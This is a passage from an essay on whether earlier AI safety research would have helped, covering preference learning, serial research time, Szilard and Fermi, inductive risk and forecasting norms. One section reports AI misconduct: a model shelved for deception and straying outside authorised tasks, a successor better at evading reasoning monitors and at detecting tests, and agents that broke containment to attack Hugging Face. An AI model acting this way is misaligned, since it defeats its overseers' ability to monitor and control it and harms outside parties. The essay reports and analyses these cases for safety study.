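The formula dates from 1952. By 2009, Peter Stone, who later chaired the AI100 panel, was training programs on human feedback with Bradley Knox, and other groups tried learning from comparisons in the early 2010s. But these programs handled simple tasks and often relied on features that a programmer had picked by hand. The 2017 version could handle video games and complicated robots because deep neural networks had recently become good at reinforcement learning. More interest in safety could have produced the small demonstrations ten or twenty years sooner, but not the more important 2017 version, which depended on those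 networks.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback became the standard way to turn a model that predicts text into an assistant. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, class it as a form of inverse reinforcement learning because it infers what people want from the choices they make. Christiano and colleagues also cited Ng and Russell's paper on inverse reinforcement learning. The early theory may therefore have contributed to the most widely used safety method, though work on ranking and ratings could have led to the same method.

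Training a model on people's comparisons of its answers does not help when those people cannot tell good behaviour from bad. If the model hides a mistake well enough, they will reward the deception.

### Looking inside trained networks

Interpretability research could in principle catch such a model. Researchers try to work out what the numbers inside a trained network represent, for instance by finding which patterns in a picture make a particular part of the network respond. *IR³* uses interpretability to look for features in a reconstructed reward function that correspond to cheating.

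Bell Labs had trained networks by the late 1980s, so researchers could have begun studying their inner workings then. They would probably have found little. In an online discussion of Soares's post *A note about differential technological development*, one participant says that small networks trained on handwritten digits learn patterns nobody can interpret, whereas much larger ones trained on photographs learn patterns that mostly make sense. If this informal remark is right, Bell Labs had the wrong kind of network to study. Interpretability is the clearest case for waiting, because most of the research needed networks that did not exist before about 2012.

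### When more people cannot replace more years

Earlier research matters most if the work has to happen in sequence. Soares's post illustrates this with an invented example in which making human-level AI safe takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 go to separate five-year projects that 180 people could do at the same time. The other 100 go to four problems that each take one person 25 consecutive years.

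Now suppose that human-level AI arrives in 2030, and compare three plans:

| Plan | Five-year projects | 25-year problems |
|---|---|---|
| All 184 people start in 2010 | Finished in 2015 | Five years short in 2030 |
| 10,000 people start in 2025 | Finished in 2030 | Twenty years short in 2030 |
| Four people start in 2005 and 180 in 2025 | Finished in 2030 | Finished in 2030 |

Only the last plan succeeds. It uses far fewer people than the second, and only four of them start early. If safety research is like this, the modesty norm could have done great harm just by discouraging a handful of theorists. But if the longest problem takes five years, a large effort that starts in 2025 is enough.

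Soares thinks much of the work has to be done in sequence. Many people can easily share the work of observing how existing models behave, but finding the right concepts may take a new generation of researchers who have grown up with the flawed concepts. Several participants in the discussion disagree. One argues that people reason badly from first principles and need experiments to correct them. Another suggests that practical methods that work well enough for each generation of AI might let that generation help make the next one safe. Ord was less certain about serial depth than about any other factor, and the business examples he knew of involved a couple of years at most.

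The technical cases do not settle the disagreement. The off-switch game came almost fifty years after Good's theorem, but nobody was working on the problem for most of that time, so the gap is not evidence of how long the work takes. Preference learning went from small demonstrations to a worldwide product in little more than a decade. Corrigibility looks more like one of Soares's long problems, since utility indifference dates from 2010 and there was still no satisfactory algorithm in 2023. However, few people worked on it, and what they were looking for may be impossible.

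Similar limits may apply to research on making AI more capable. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* considers what happens if AI systems take over AI research but some of the work must still be done in sequence. Depending on how tight that constraint is, progress accelerates more slowly or never becomes explosive, which would leave more time for safety. AI systems doing research might also solve the long safety problems in less than 25 years, although people would have to trust their answers.

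### Is time what is missing in 2026?

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that the company had dropped the plan because the model fell short of OpenAI's standards for alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches its developers' intentions. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

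A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was ready for release in November. This quick recovery suggests that OpenAI needed weeks of engineering rather than decades of theory. But the evidence that the new model is safer is mixed. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but about the same scores as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. The system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), adds that in some tests the model was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. It also showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested, which would make its good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of safety.

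Containment has also failed in practice. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR found in its *Brief independent investigation* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Russell and colleagues had recommended research on containers more than ten years earlier, and their warning has proved relevant, as has Weld and Etzioni's story of the deleted files.

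Some companies are now trying to make more time for safety work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model so that the company could improve security and alignment. Anthropic can afford to hire, so the delay suggests that extra staff could not do all the necessary work while development continued at full speed. Even insiders disagree about how long such a delay should be. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many employees doubt their companies' strongest internal models can be safely released. Some of them think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop.

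Safety researchers therefore lack time, among other things, but much of what they lack is time working with capable models. Nobody in 1990 could have studied how a language model behaves when it detects that it is being tested. Researchers could still have worked on what it means for a system to have a goal and how an observer could tell, and they could have trained students. A larger and more experienced field would have been most useful from 2017 to 2022, when preference learning worked but few people felt any urgency.

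### The risk of speeding up AI

More attention to human-level AI could also have brought the danger closer. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) describes the idea, which Nick Bostrom named in 2002, of holding back dangerous technologies while speeding up the ones that improve safety. This is hard to do when the same research advances both kinds of technology.

Preference learning did both by making language models easier to direct, which also made them far more useful and attractive to investors. Sun and van der Schaar use "alignment" interchangeably with "post-training", by which they mean optimising a model to gain specific capabilities. Legg's career raises the same worry on a larger scale, since he was concerned about superhuman machines early on but still co-founded one of the companies that did most to bring them closer.

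In Soares's example, the effect on the long problems is simple to calculate:

consecutive years gained = years by which safety research starts sooner − years by which AI arrives sooner

If earlier attention had started work on safety theory fifteen years sooner and brought human-level AI forward by five, researchers would have had ten more years to develop the theory. Soares argues that most research that advances both safety and capabilities does more harm than good, because it mainly helps with work that many people could do later and shortens the time left for work that must be done in sequence. Some participants in the discussion reply that progress in capabilities comes from larger models and more computing power, and that interpretability research hardly affects it.

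The risk was probably small before about 2010. Deep learning needed computers and datasets that did not yet exist and that discussion in 1985 could not have supplied, while the theory of corrigible agents needed neither. The risk became serious after 2010, when enthusiasm could attract money to buy computing power. Early theoretical work therefore offered more benefit relative to its danger than later practical work, even though it was less likely to be directly useful.

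### How far the question can be settled

The easiest question to settle is when particular results could have appeared. The off-switch game could have appeared in the 1960s and a simple form of inverse reinforcement learning in the 1970s, but modern preference learning and most interpretability could not have come much before they did. It is also fairly clear that early theory alone would not have fixed the faults OpenAI found in GPT-6.1 Astra.

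The value of a larger field is much harder to estimate. Nobody knows how fast it would have grown, whether its researchers would have spent the 1980s on safeguards for expert systems, or how much sooner they would have turned to neural networks. The known cases are also a biased sample, since they include only ideas that somebody eventually had. Thirty more years of work might have produced a useful idea that nobody has had yet.

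A large technical programme in the 1980s would probably have been mostly wasted. Funding a few theorists and a steady supply of students from the 1990s on would have been cheap and might have helped a good deal, depending on how much of the work has to happen in sequence. If researchers eventually learn to make advanced AI reliably safe, historians will be able to trace the steps and see which of them needed large models. If most of the steps were conceptual and had to follow one another, rather than being a short series of experiments on large models, then the field lost a lot of time by starting late.

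## Caution about claims and caution about action

Nobody in 1990 knew whether safety research would take five years or forty, or how soon anyone would need the results. Caution in that position can mean avoiding unproven claims, as a scientist would, or preparing for outcomes nobody has ruled out, as a decision-maker would. The same person can say that no evidence supports a date for human-level AI and still fund safety research in case it comes early. Defenders of the modesty norm usually have the scientist's caution in mind and critics the decision-maker's, so both sides can be right.

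### Fermi, Szilard and the 10% chance

Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard, two physicists who had left Europe for New York, disagreed in early 1939 about what caution required. Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If an atom that absorbs one neutron releases two or more, those neutrons can break up further atoms, releasing a vast amount of energy. He spent years looking for an element that behaved this way. According to his recollections, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, he gave up in December 1938 and wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent. A few weeks later he heard that Otto Hahn, in Germany, had found that uranium atoms split in two when they absorb a neutron. Szilard realised that the fragments ought to give off neutrons, which might make a bomb possible. He expected a war and wanted physicists outside Germany to keep the matter secret.

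Szilard asked Isidor Rabi, a physics professor at Columbia University, to pass this on to Fermi, who also worked there. Fermi's response was "Nuts!" Rabi and Szilard went to his office to ask why. Fermi said a chain reaction was a remote possibility, and when Rabi asked what he meant by remote, he said 10%. Rabi answered that 10% is not remote if we may die of it, and that he would get excited if a doctor told him he had a 10% chance of dying of pneumonia. Szilard thought this conversation set the difference between their positions from then on. Both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down the possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that a chain reaction would happen and taking precautions.

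Szilard's first precaution was to test whether fission releases neutrons. He borrowed $2,000 from an inventor, rented a gram of radium, and had a block of beryllium sent from England, because radium inside beryllium produces slow neutrons. On 3 March 1939 he and Walter Zinn aimed these at uranium and in one afternoon saw the faster neutrons that fission gives off. Fermi also acted on his 10% estimate. He had set up a different experiment to answer the same question, and it worked once he borrowed Szilard's neutron source.

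They disagreed more seriously about secrecy. Both teams sent their results to a journal and asked it to delay publication. Fermi wanted to publish but went along with the majority. Then Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris, which Szilard had asked in February to keep quiet, published the same discovery. Fermi now saw no sense in holding back, and Columbia published too.

In July, Szilard calculated that uranium combined with graphite looked very promising, and urged Fermi to start building at once. Fermi replied coolly, and the head of the department thought nothing useful could happen before the autumn. Szilard therefore went to Albert Einstein, who signed a letter to President Roosevelt dated 2 August. A government committee met in October and promised $6,000 for graphite, which arrived the following spring. Szilard recalled that in the meantime nobody in the United States ran a single experiment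 aimed at a chain reaction in natural uranium. In June 1940 officials dissolved a group of scientific advisers that included Fermi and Szilard. They feared that if the uranium work failed, Congress might ask why the government had spent so much on the advice of recent immigrants. That delayed the work by another six months. A reactor in Chicago sustained a chain reaction in December 1942.

People who warn about AI like this story, and *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a web page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book on AI risk, retells it. The story needs some care because the fullest account comes from Szilard, who was remembering an argument he had won. The outcome also does not show that 10% was a bad estimate, since things with a 10% chance sometimes happen and Szilard himself had given up hope only weeks earlier. Stories about remote possibilities that came to nothing are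 also less likely to survive.

Szilard's precautions also had effects he did not want. He feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb, which it never did. The letter he drafted for Einstein helped to start the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build one. The Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) describes his later opposition to the weapon.

The case does show that Fermi's estimate and Szilard's first precaution were compatible, because someone could think a chain reaction unlikely and still spend $2,000 to find out whether it was possible.

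Bengio cites the disagreement in his 2023 account of why he had neglected AI's dangers. He credits the distinction between the two kinds of caution to Allan Dafoe, who had joined Russell in criticising Etzioni's reading of the 2016 poll. Bengio asks AI researchers to avoid unsupported claims when they speak as scientists, and to take precautions under uncertainty when they make decisions. He thinks this is hard for them because they are used to running many controlled experiments before drawing a conclusion. Nobody can gather statistics on machines more capable than people, because nobody has experience with them.

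The analogy with 1939 is also weakest here. Szilard had one question, whether fission releases neutrons, that he could answer by measurement in an afternoon, whereas no experiment in 1985 could have shown whether human-level AI was near.

Some AI researchers kept the two kinds of caution separate. David McAllester, for example, was very uncertain about when human-level machines would arrive but supported safety research. The 2009 AAAI panel was quicker to turn its doubts about the danger into plans for reassuring the public.

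### How much evidence is enough?

Philosophers have argued since the 1940s about whether caution about claims can be cleanly separated from caution about action, with scientists responsible for the first and politicians for the second. The dispute concerns inductive risk, which is the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, weighed by the harm each error would do.

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists cannot avoid such weighing. Their job includes accepting or rejecting hypotheses, and evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough. That depends on how serious a mistake would be. We want to be surer that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered what probability of an uncontrollable chain reaction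 the Manhattan Project's scientists had been willing to accept for the first bomb, and whether they had thought of the problem in those terms.

If Rudner is right, there is no neutral standard of proof for statements about AI. Someone who requires near certainty before saying that advanced AI may be dangerous, but little evidence before saying that it is not, has in effect decided that a false alarm is worse than a missed danger. That choice may be defensible for a field that wants to protect its reputation, but it is harder to justify for everyone else who would have to live with the machines.

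Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argued that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses; they should work out how probable each one is and leave decisions to whoever has to act. Suppose tests make it very probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That might be good enough for inoculating pet monkeys but not children, and the hypothesis doesn't specify who will receive the vaccine. A general scientific law has so many uses that no single probability threshold could suit them all.

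The conversation in Fermi's office did, in the end, follow Jeffrey's division of labour. Fermi gave the probability, 10%, and Rabi considered what it meant for people who might die, but only after Rabi had pressed for a number. Fermi's earlier "Nuts!" had sounded like a rejection, and Szilard could not have told from it whether Fermi meant 10% or one in a million. Academic AI researchers under the modesty norm seldom gave anyone a number, so they did not follow Jeffrey's advice either.

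Rudner anticipated this objection and replied that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is right, so the same problem arises again. His reply is clever but does little to weaken the objection. A forecaster who says 5% when the evidence supports 6% has made a small mistake that will change few decisions, whereas a wrong yes or no can change all of them.

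Douglas (2000) gives a better reply in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, arguing that scientists make risky choices long before they have a probability to report. In 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats that had been given dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years. Pathologists classified the same slides of the female rats' livers three times, for Dow, the US Environmental Protection Agency and the paper industry, and counted a different number of tumours each time. The seven pathologists in the third review could not agree and decided by majority vote.

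A pathologist who counts borderline cases in rats as cancer makes dioxin look more dangerous, and regulators may then impose costs on industry needlessly. One who leaves them out may expose the public to harm. Hiding which rats had received dioxin would normally reduce bias, but the higher doses had damaged the livers in ways any pathologist could see. Regulators who get only the final count cannot undo the pathologist's judgments. Douglas argues that values can help scientists decide which error to risk when the evidence is unclear, but cannot serve as evidence.

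The argument applies to informal forecasts as well as laboratory statistics, because inductive risk arises wherever true premises could still lead to a false conclusion, as Hicks, Magnus and Wright point out in their *reply to MacGillivray*. Forecasts of human-level AI involve choices much like the pathologists'. For example, the 2023 survey of researchers produced a much later date for occupations than for tasks. A scientist who gives a government only one of those dates has made a consequential choice, however neutral the number looks. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that critics found faults in Rudner's argument but holds that scientists who advise policy makers cannot avoid value judgments in practice.

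Jeffrey's advice still solves much of the problem. If researchers give a probability and state their assumptions, other people can do most of the weighing, which they cannot do if researchers stay silent or issue a flat denial.

### When preparation is worth its cost

Someone who has a probability can compare the cost of preparing with the expected benefit. Preparation pays when

p × L × r > C

Here p is the chance of the harm, L is its size, r is the share of it that the preparation would avert, and C is what the preparation costs. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a disaster that would cost $1 trillion, and that a research programme costing $100 million would avert 1% of the loss. In millions of dollars, the expected benefit is

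0.05 × 1,000,000 × 0.01 = 500

A 5% chance of disaster is far too low for a scientist to assert that the disaster is coming. But refusing to fund the programme for that reason would be a mistake, because at 5% the programme is worth five times its cost. It is worth funding at any probability above 1%.

A 5% chance of disaster from AI would not have been an outlandish estimate in the 1970s. The sceptical version of Laplace's method gave a 29% chance of human-level AI in the fifty years after 1976. If such a machine had a one-in-six chance of causing a disaster, the combined chance would be about 5%. The one-in-six figure is invented, but anyone dismissing the risk would have needed a reason to use a much smaller one.

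The result depends on r as much as on p. If early research would avert only 0.1% of the loss, the programme is worth $50 million, half its cost. A researcher who said in 1990 that nobody could usefully study machines that did not exist was in effect arguing that r was tiny, which was a relevant reason for not doing the work. "Nobody has shown that human-level AI is coming" was a relevant reason only if it meant that p was tiny.

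Szilard's version of caution also differs from the formula. If he had literally assumed that the harm would happen, he would have set p at 1 and paid up to $10 billion for a programme worth $500 million. The difference hardly mattered for a $2,000 experiment, but it would matter greatly for a proposal to stop all AI research. Jeffrey makes a related criticism of the minimax rule, which recommends the option with the least bad worst case. He calls it extremely pessimistic because it amounts to assuming the least favourable probabilities.

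### Can large enough stakes justify anything?

The formula seems to justify too much. If the loss is a million times larger, the same programme is worth its cost at any probability above one in 100 million. Anyone could then demand money to protect against any disaster they described, as long as it was big enough. Jeffrey notes that Pascal's wager, the argument for commitment to God because so much is at stake, follows this pattern. Using made-up values for success and wasted effort, he calculates that searching for knowledge can be rational even if the chance that knowledge is attainable is as low as one in a thousand.

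The reasoning breaks down at very small probabilities because nobody can estimate them well enough. Evidence can hardly ever distinguish one in 100 million from one in 100 billion, yet the decision may depend on which it is. With an estimate of 5%, the programme in the example would still be worthwhile even if the estimate were four times too high. Jeffrey adds that the leading school of statisticians in his day thought there were often no grounds for giving any number. The chance of human-level AI was never so small that nobody could guess it. In 1972, more than a quarter of the computer scientists Michie polled expected it within twenty years. They were wrong about the date, but the fact that so many specialists expected it distinguishes it from a possibility made up to win an argument. Michie also asked about the risk that intelligent machines would take over human affairs, and only about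 half of those who answered called it negligible.

Preparation can also do harm, and large stakes magnify that harm as much as the benefit. In the example, suppose the research programme attracts attention to AI and so raises the chance of disaster from 5% to 5.05%. That increase would roughly cancel the research's expected benefit, and the $100 million would be wasted. Szilard's part in developing the American atomic bomb and Shane Legg's part in founding DeepMind suggest that such effects are plausible. When a disaster is extremely unlikely to begin with, nobody can say whether a precaution is more likely to prevent it or to cause it.

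Even a precaution that passes the test may not deserve the money. If a second $100 million would avert only another 0.1% of the loss, the spending should stop after the first. A vaccination campaign that returns twenty times its cost should come before a research programme that returns five times its cost. Waiting may also be better, because the same $100 million might avert 2% of the loss if researchers spent it ten years later, when they could examine real systems. The case for waiting fails if the work has to start early to finish in time, as with Russell's asteroid. So high stakes can justify a modest amount of early work without justifying unlimited spending or a halt to the field.

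### Reticence in climate science

In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments accepted a similar principle for the environment, that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective" measures. But governments could apply this principle sensibly only if scientists gave them a fair idea of how bad the damage might be. Some climate scientists think their colleagues' caution about claims made the danger look smaller than it was.

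In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007), the NASA climate scientist James Hansen describes testifying in a lawsuit that the sea was likely to rise by more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing. A lawyer challenged him to name one glaciologist who publicly agreed. Hansen could not name one on the spot, though he had sensed deep concern in private conversations and emails. He also recalls that when the glaciologist John Mercer warned in 1978 that the West Antarctic ice sheet could disintegrate, the scientists who called this alarmist seemed to gain authority. After Hansen's 1981 paper on the effects of fossil fuels, the Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his research.

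Hansen suggested that scientists worry more about raising a false alarm than about failing to warn of a real danger, because the embarrassment of a false alarm comes sooner. He admitted that he could not see how to prove that this reticence existed. His own forecast was bold. He supposed that melting ice sheets would add a centimetre to sea level between 2005 and 2015 and that this amount would double every decade, which gives a rise of around five metres this century. He conceded that he could not prove the doubling time. BioEd Online reported that some colleagues were uncomfortable with his impatience.

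To find evidence that did not depend on one person's memories, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, compared what happened with past projections by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the international body that assesses climate research. In 2001 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year on average, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Summer sea ice in the Arctic also shrank faster than the models had predicted.

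The IPCC's 2007 report projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100. The range left out any acceleration in the flow of ice into the sea, because the report's authors thought the models were too unreliable. Richard Alley, a lead author, said they did not know enough to give an answer. That was reasonable caution about a claim. But as Hansen complained, the report still printed a range, and the press took it to mean that scientists now expected a smaller rise than before. Leaving out the acceleration had in practice given readers an estimate that treated it as close to zero.

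Brysse and colleagues also interviewed scientists who had worked on ozone and Antarctic ice. Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, thought researchers' best guesses for many climate scenarios were worse than those in the IPCC's report. One reason for the gap may be what happened in 1992, when NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than they expected, no hole appeared, and newspapers accused NASA of causing panic. A spokesman said the agency would not issue another press release until it had a complete story. A hole comparable to some of the Antarctic ones did open over the Arctic in 2011.

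Brysse and colleagues call this tendency "erring on the side of least drama". They think political attacks explain only part of it, since geologists were also slow to accept that a meteorite had killed the dinosaurs, and no industry had a stake in that. Scientists value restraint and usually demand strong proof before they report an effect, so they miss real effects more readily than they announce false ones.

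The evidence is only suggestive, because it covers few quantities and several of the studies that Brysse and colleagues cite use much the same observations. The IPCC's first report predicted more warming than occurred, and the panel's later temperature projections were roughly right. Alexis Berg, a Harvard researcher, objected in Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence* that climate scientists have made broadly consistent projections since at least the 1980s. The case for a bias is strongest for sea level and ice, where the physics was least certain.

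Campaigners can confuse the two kinds of caution in the opposite direction, denying doubts because they assume nobody will act without certainty. Asterisk's *Merchants of Certainty* accuses the climate movement of this and argues that the uncertainty was always reason enough to cut emissions.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The 2007 report's omission of ice flow is the closest parallel to the modesty norm. AI researchers who declined to give a date for human-level AI did not claim it was far away, but people could easily take their silence to mean that. NASA's embarrassment over the Arctic also resembles the field's reaction to its founders' failed predictions.

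The cases differ in other ways. Climate scientists published projections, so Brysse and colleagues could check them against measurements. AI researchers published so few between 1972 and 2005 that nobody can show a bias in either direction. The median date in the one poll from the start of the period turned out too early, which counts against the critics. The clearest evidence of undue caution about AI comes from forecasts made after 2015, when the modesty norm was already weakening.

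Climate scientists also had a much stronger basis for an estimate. They understood why greenhouse gases warm the planet, and satellites could measure how much mass the ice sheets were losing. An AI researcher in 1985 had no comparable theory or measurements, and so had a better excuse than the IPCC for not giving a best estimate.

Climate and AI researchers also faced different pressures. A dramatic claim about the climate is nearly always bad news, and Hansen believed that making one had lost him a grant, whereas a dramatic claim about AI can be a promise, and promises have often brought in money. AI researchers could therefore gain by exaggerating what their machines would soon do while saying little about the dangers. A general bias against drama would not explain that combination.

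## What norm would have served better

AI researchers needed a norm that discouraged extravagant promises but not forecasts or warnings. They had a good chance to adopt one around 1985, when Drew McDermott's panel had just asked the field to discipline itself and sponsors were still generous. They could have pursued human-level AI openly and measured their progress, or regularly polled themselves about when it would come. They could have given words like "unlikely" fixed meanings, agreed in advance how to respond to dangerous capabilities, or paid a few people to study unlikely disasters.

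Any alternative has to improve on what the field did, which was to stay silent about human-level AI. Silence took no effort and saved researchers from repeating Herbert Simon's embarrassment, but it did not stop companies from overselling expert systems. It also produced no forecasts and almost no preparation. A better norm would have had to produce both without damaging the field's credibility, using the money and methods of the 1980s.

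### Open pursuit with a measure of progress

People who announce a grand goal need some way to tell whether they are getting closer to it. One of the measures that AI companies now take most seriously already existed in 1985. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Frederick Jelinek's speech group at IBM had introduced perplexity in 1977:

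perplexity = 1 / (geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the words that came next)

Suppose a model gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 just before each one appears. The geometric mean is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better. Researchers could also have compared programs with people, because Claude Shannon had asked people to guess the next letter of a text in 1951 and used their guesses to estimate how predictable English was to them.

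In 1985, however, researchers had little reason to choose perplexity, because most still expected language programs to rely on handwritten knowledge. They would more likely have chosen chess, where programs were improving steadily and had numerical ratings like human players. The ratings would have risen year after year up to Deep Blue, which could only play chess.

The main objection to open pursuit of human-level machines is that researchers can't tell which measure tracks general ability until they have made a good deal of progress towards it. A rising score on the wrong measure makes the first-step fallacy more persuasive, and forecasts based on that score could be precise and badly wrong.

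Open pursuit of human-level AI could have found funding, since sponsors in the 1980s paid for Cyc and for Japan's Fifth Generation project. But the Fifth Generation ended in 1992 well short of its aims, and more projects like it would have further damaged the field's credibility. Open pursuit might have led more people to think about the dangers, as it did with Shane Legg, but it would also have drawn talent into making machines more capable.

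### Regular polls that someone scores

A regular poll would have been a less ambitious norm. Donald Michie had already run a poll in 1972, and the AAAI could have mailed a similar questionnaire to its members every two years for little more than the cost of postage. Michie had offered a choice of dates, but AAAI members could have given probabilities anonymously, and the AAAI could have scored these with the Brier score, which dates from 1950.

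The long-range question about human-level AI would not have taught anyone much for decades. But the same form could have included twenty questions about the next few years, such as the chance that a program would transcribe ordinary speech with a given error rate by 1990. Five polls would have produced a hundred such questions by the mid-1990s. Suppose the members gave each event a 20% chance. If they were well calibrated, about 20 of the events would happen, give or take 4. If 35 happened instead, the members had almost certainly been expecting too little. (The "give or take 4" assumes independent outcomes, so in practice the organisers would have needed more questions.)

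The Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel, which began in 2025, works much like this, with over 330 experts and 60 superforecasters. One of its failures shows why short-range questions are useful. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* recounts how, in late 2025, the panel forecast AI's best score on a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this was only 5 of 15 problems and that earlier models had together solved 3, so the jump was smaller than it looked. Still, the experts learned within weeks that they had probably been too cautious. A quarter of the superforecasters had expected at least 60% by 2030, and the institute can now check whether those who did best on this question also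 do best on others.

A repeated panel can also show who is changing their mind. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel members again about AI's effect on society by 2040, the average answer rose only slightly. But 15% of participants had raised their forecasts by more than a point on the ten-point scale, and 11% had lowered theirs by as much. Polling different people each time would have hidden most of that movement.

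Polls can lend guesses a false authority, though, and the same panel provides a good example. Its first report stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows that the institute had asked something else, namely what percentage of the panel's own members would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of events. The two can differ a lot. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it by mistake if it does not. Her best estimate of the percentage is then

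0.23 × 85 + 0.77 × 20 ≈ 35

The question and its scenarios ran to three and a half pages. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading it, and nobody can now tell how many others did. The institute corrected its wording and defended the question, saying it could score the answers later, whereas people might still disagree in 2030 about whether progress had been rapid. Titotal suggests asking both a plain question, to learn what experts believe, and one that can be scored, to learn whether to trust them.

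Careful wording can mislead too. The panel gave probabilities that AI would help solve a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. A problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, agrees, and Clay waits at least two years after publication. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he found this rule and put the chance for 2027 at 2%. He gave 40% for 2030, about double the median of the experts and of the other superforecasters.

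Under Clay's rule, the recent proof of the Riemann hypothesis can't count as a solution before late 2028, so Mayland's 2% forecast will score almost perfectly. He read the question correctly, but a journalist who reported a 2% chance of AI solving one of these problems by 2027 would have badly misinformed readers. Anyone who publishes a poll should print the exact question beside the number.

There is some evidence that collective forecasts work in general. A study of about a million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms found that the forecasts generally matched how often events happened, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026). The study also found systematic bias in some highly consequential areas, which is a reason to keep scoring forecasts against outcomes.

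Polls would have suited the field well in 1985. They were cheap, the methods existed, and a researcher with an unfashionable view could have expressed it without risking a grant. They would have helped less with preparation, because publishing a 20% chance of human-level AI would not have funded research on how to control it.

### Words with fixed probabilities

Many researchers dislike giving numbers, and the IPCC has a compromise. Since 2001 its authors have used certain words only for certain ranges of probability. The main ones are:

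| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Confidence in a finding is rated separately, from very low to very high, according to how much evidence there is and how well it agrees.

The IPCC did not exist in 1985, but Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's office of estimates, had proposed a similar scale in 1964. He recalled a 1951 report that called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on that phrase what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

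AI researchers had the same trouble with "not in the foreseeable future". The sceptical estimates from Laplace's method were 14% within twenty years of 1976 and 29% within fifty. On the IPCC's scale, both are "unlikely" but not "very unlikely". A researcher could have said "unlikely" without sounding like a crank, and a reader who looked up the term would have learned that it allows for a chance of almost one in three. Had the One Hundred Year Study's 2016 panel used the scale, it would also have had to choose a range when it wrote that a race of superhuman robots was probably not even possible.

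Readers often do not look up the definition of a term like "very likely". In experiments by the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues, people took it to mean considerably less than 90%, even when they had the definitions in front of them. Printing the probability range next to the term helps.

The more damaging problem is that authors can still decline to use the scale. The IPCC had it in 2007 and still left faster ice flow out of its sea-level projections. It also normally attaches likelihood terms to findings in which its authors have high confidence. In 1985 nobody could have had high confidence about when human-level AI would arrive, so researchers who followed the IPCC's practice could have gone on saying nothing. The scale would have been more useful for reporting the results of a poll than for replacing one.

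### Conditional plans

Researchers can also prepare without agreeing on any probability. In a conditional plan, they name a capability and say what they will do if a machine acquires it. John McCarthy could have signed such a plan in 1985 without narrowing his estimate that human-level AI was 5 to 500 years away.

Biologists had recently shown that scientists could organise precautions against a danger nobody had demonstrated. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or inserting genes from tumour viruses. The following February about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar to decide how the work could resume. They matched precautions to the estimated risk, agreeing that the safest experiments needed only some care in an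 ordinary laboratory, that riskier ones required sealed rooms and bacteria too weak to survive outside, and that the most dangerous ones should not be done yet.

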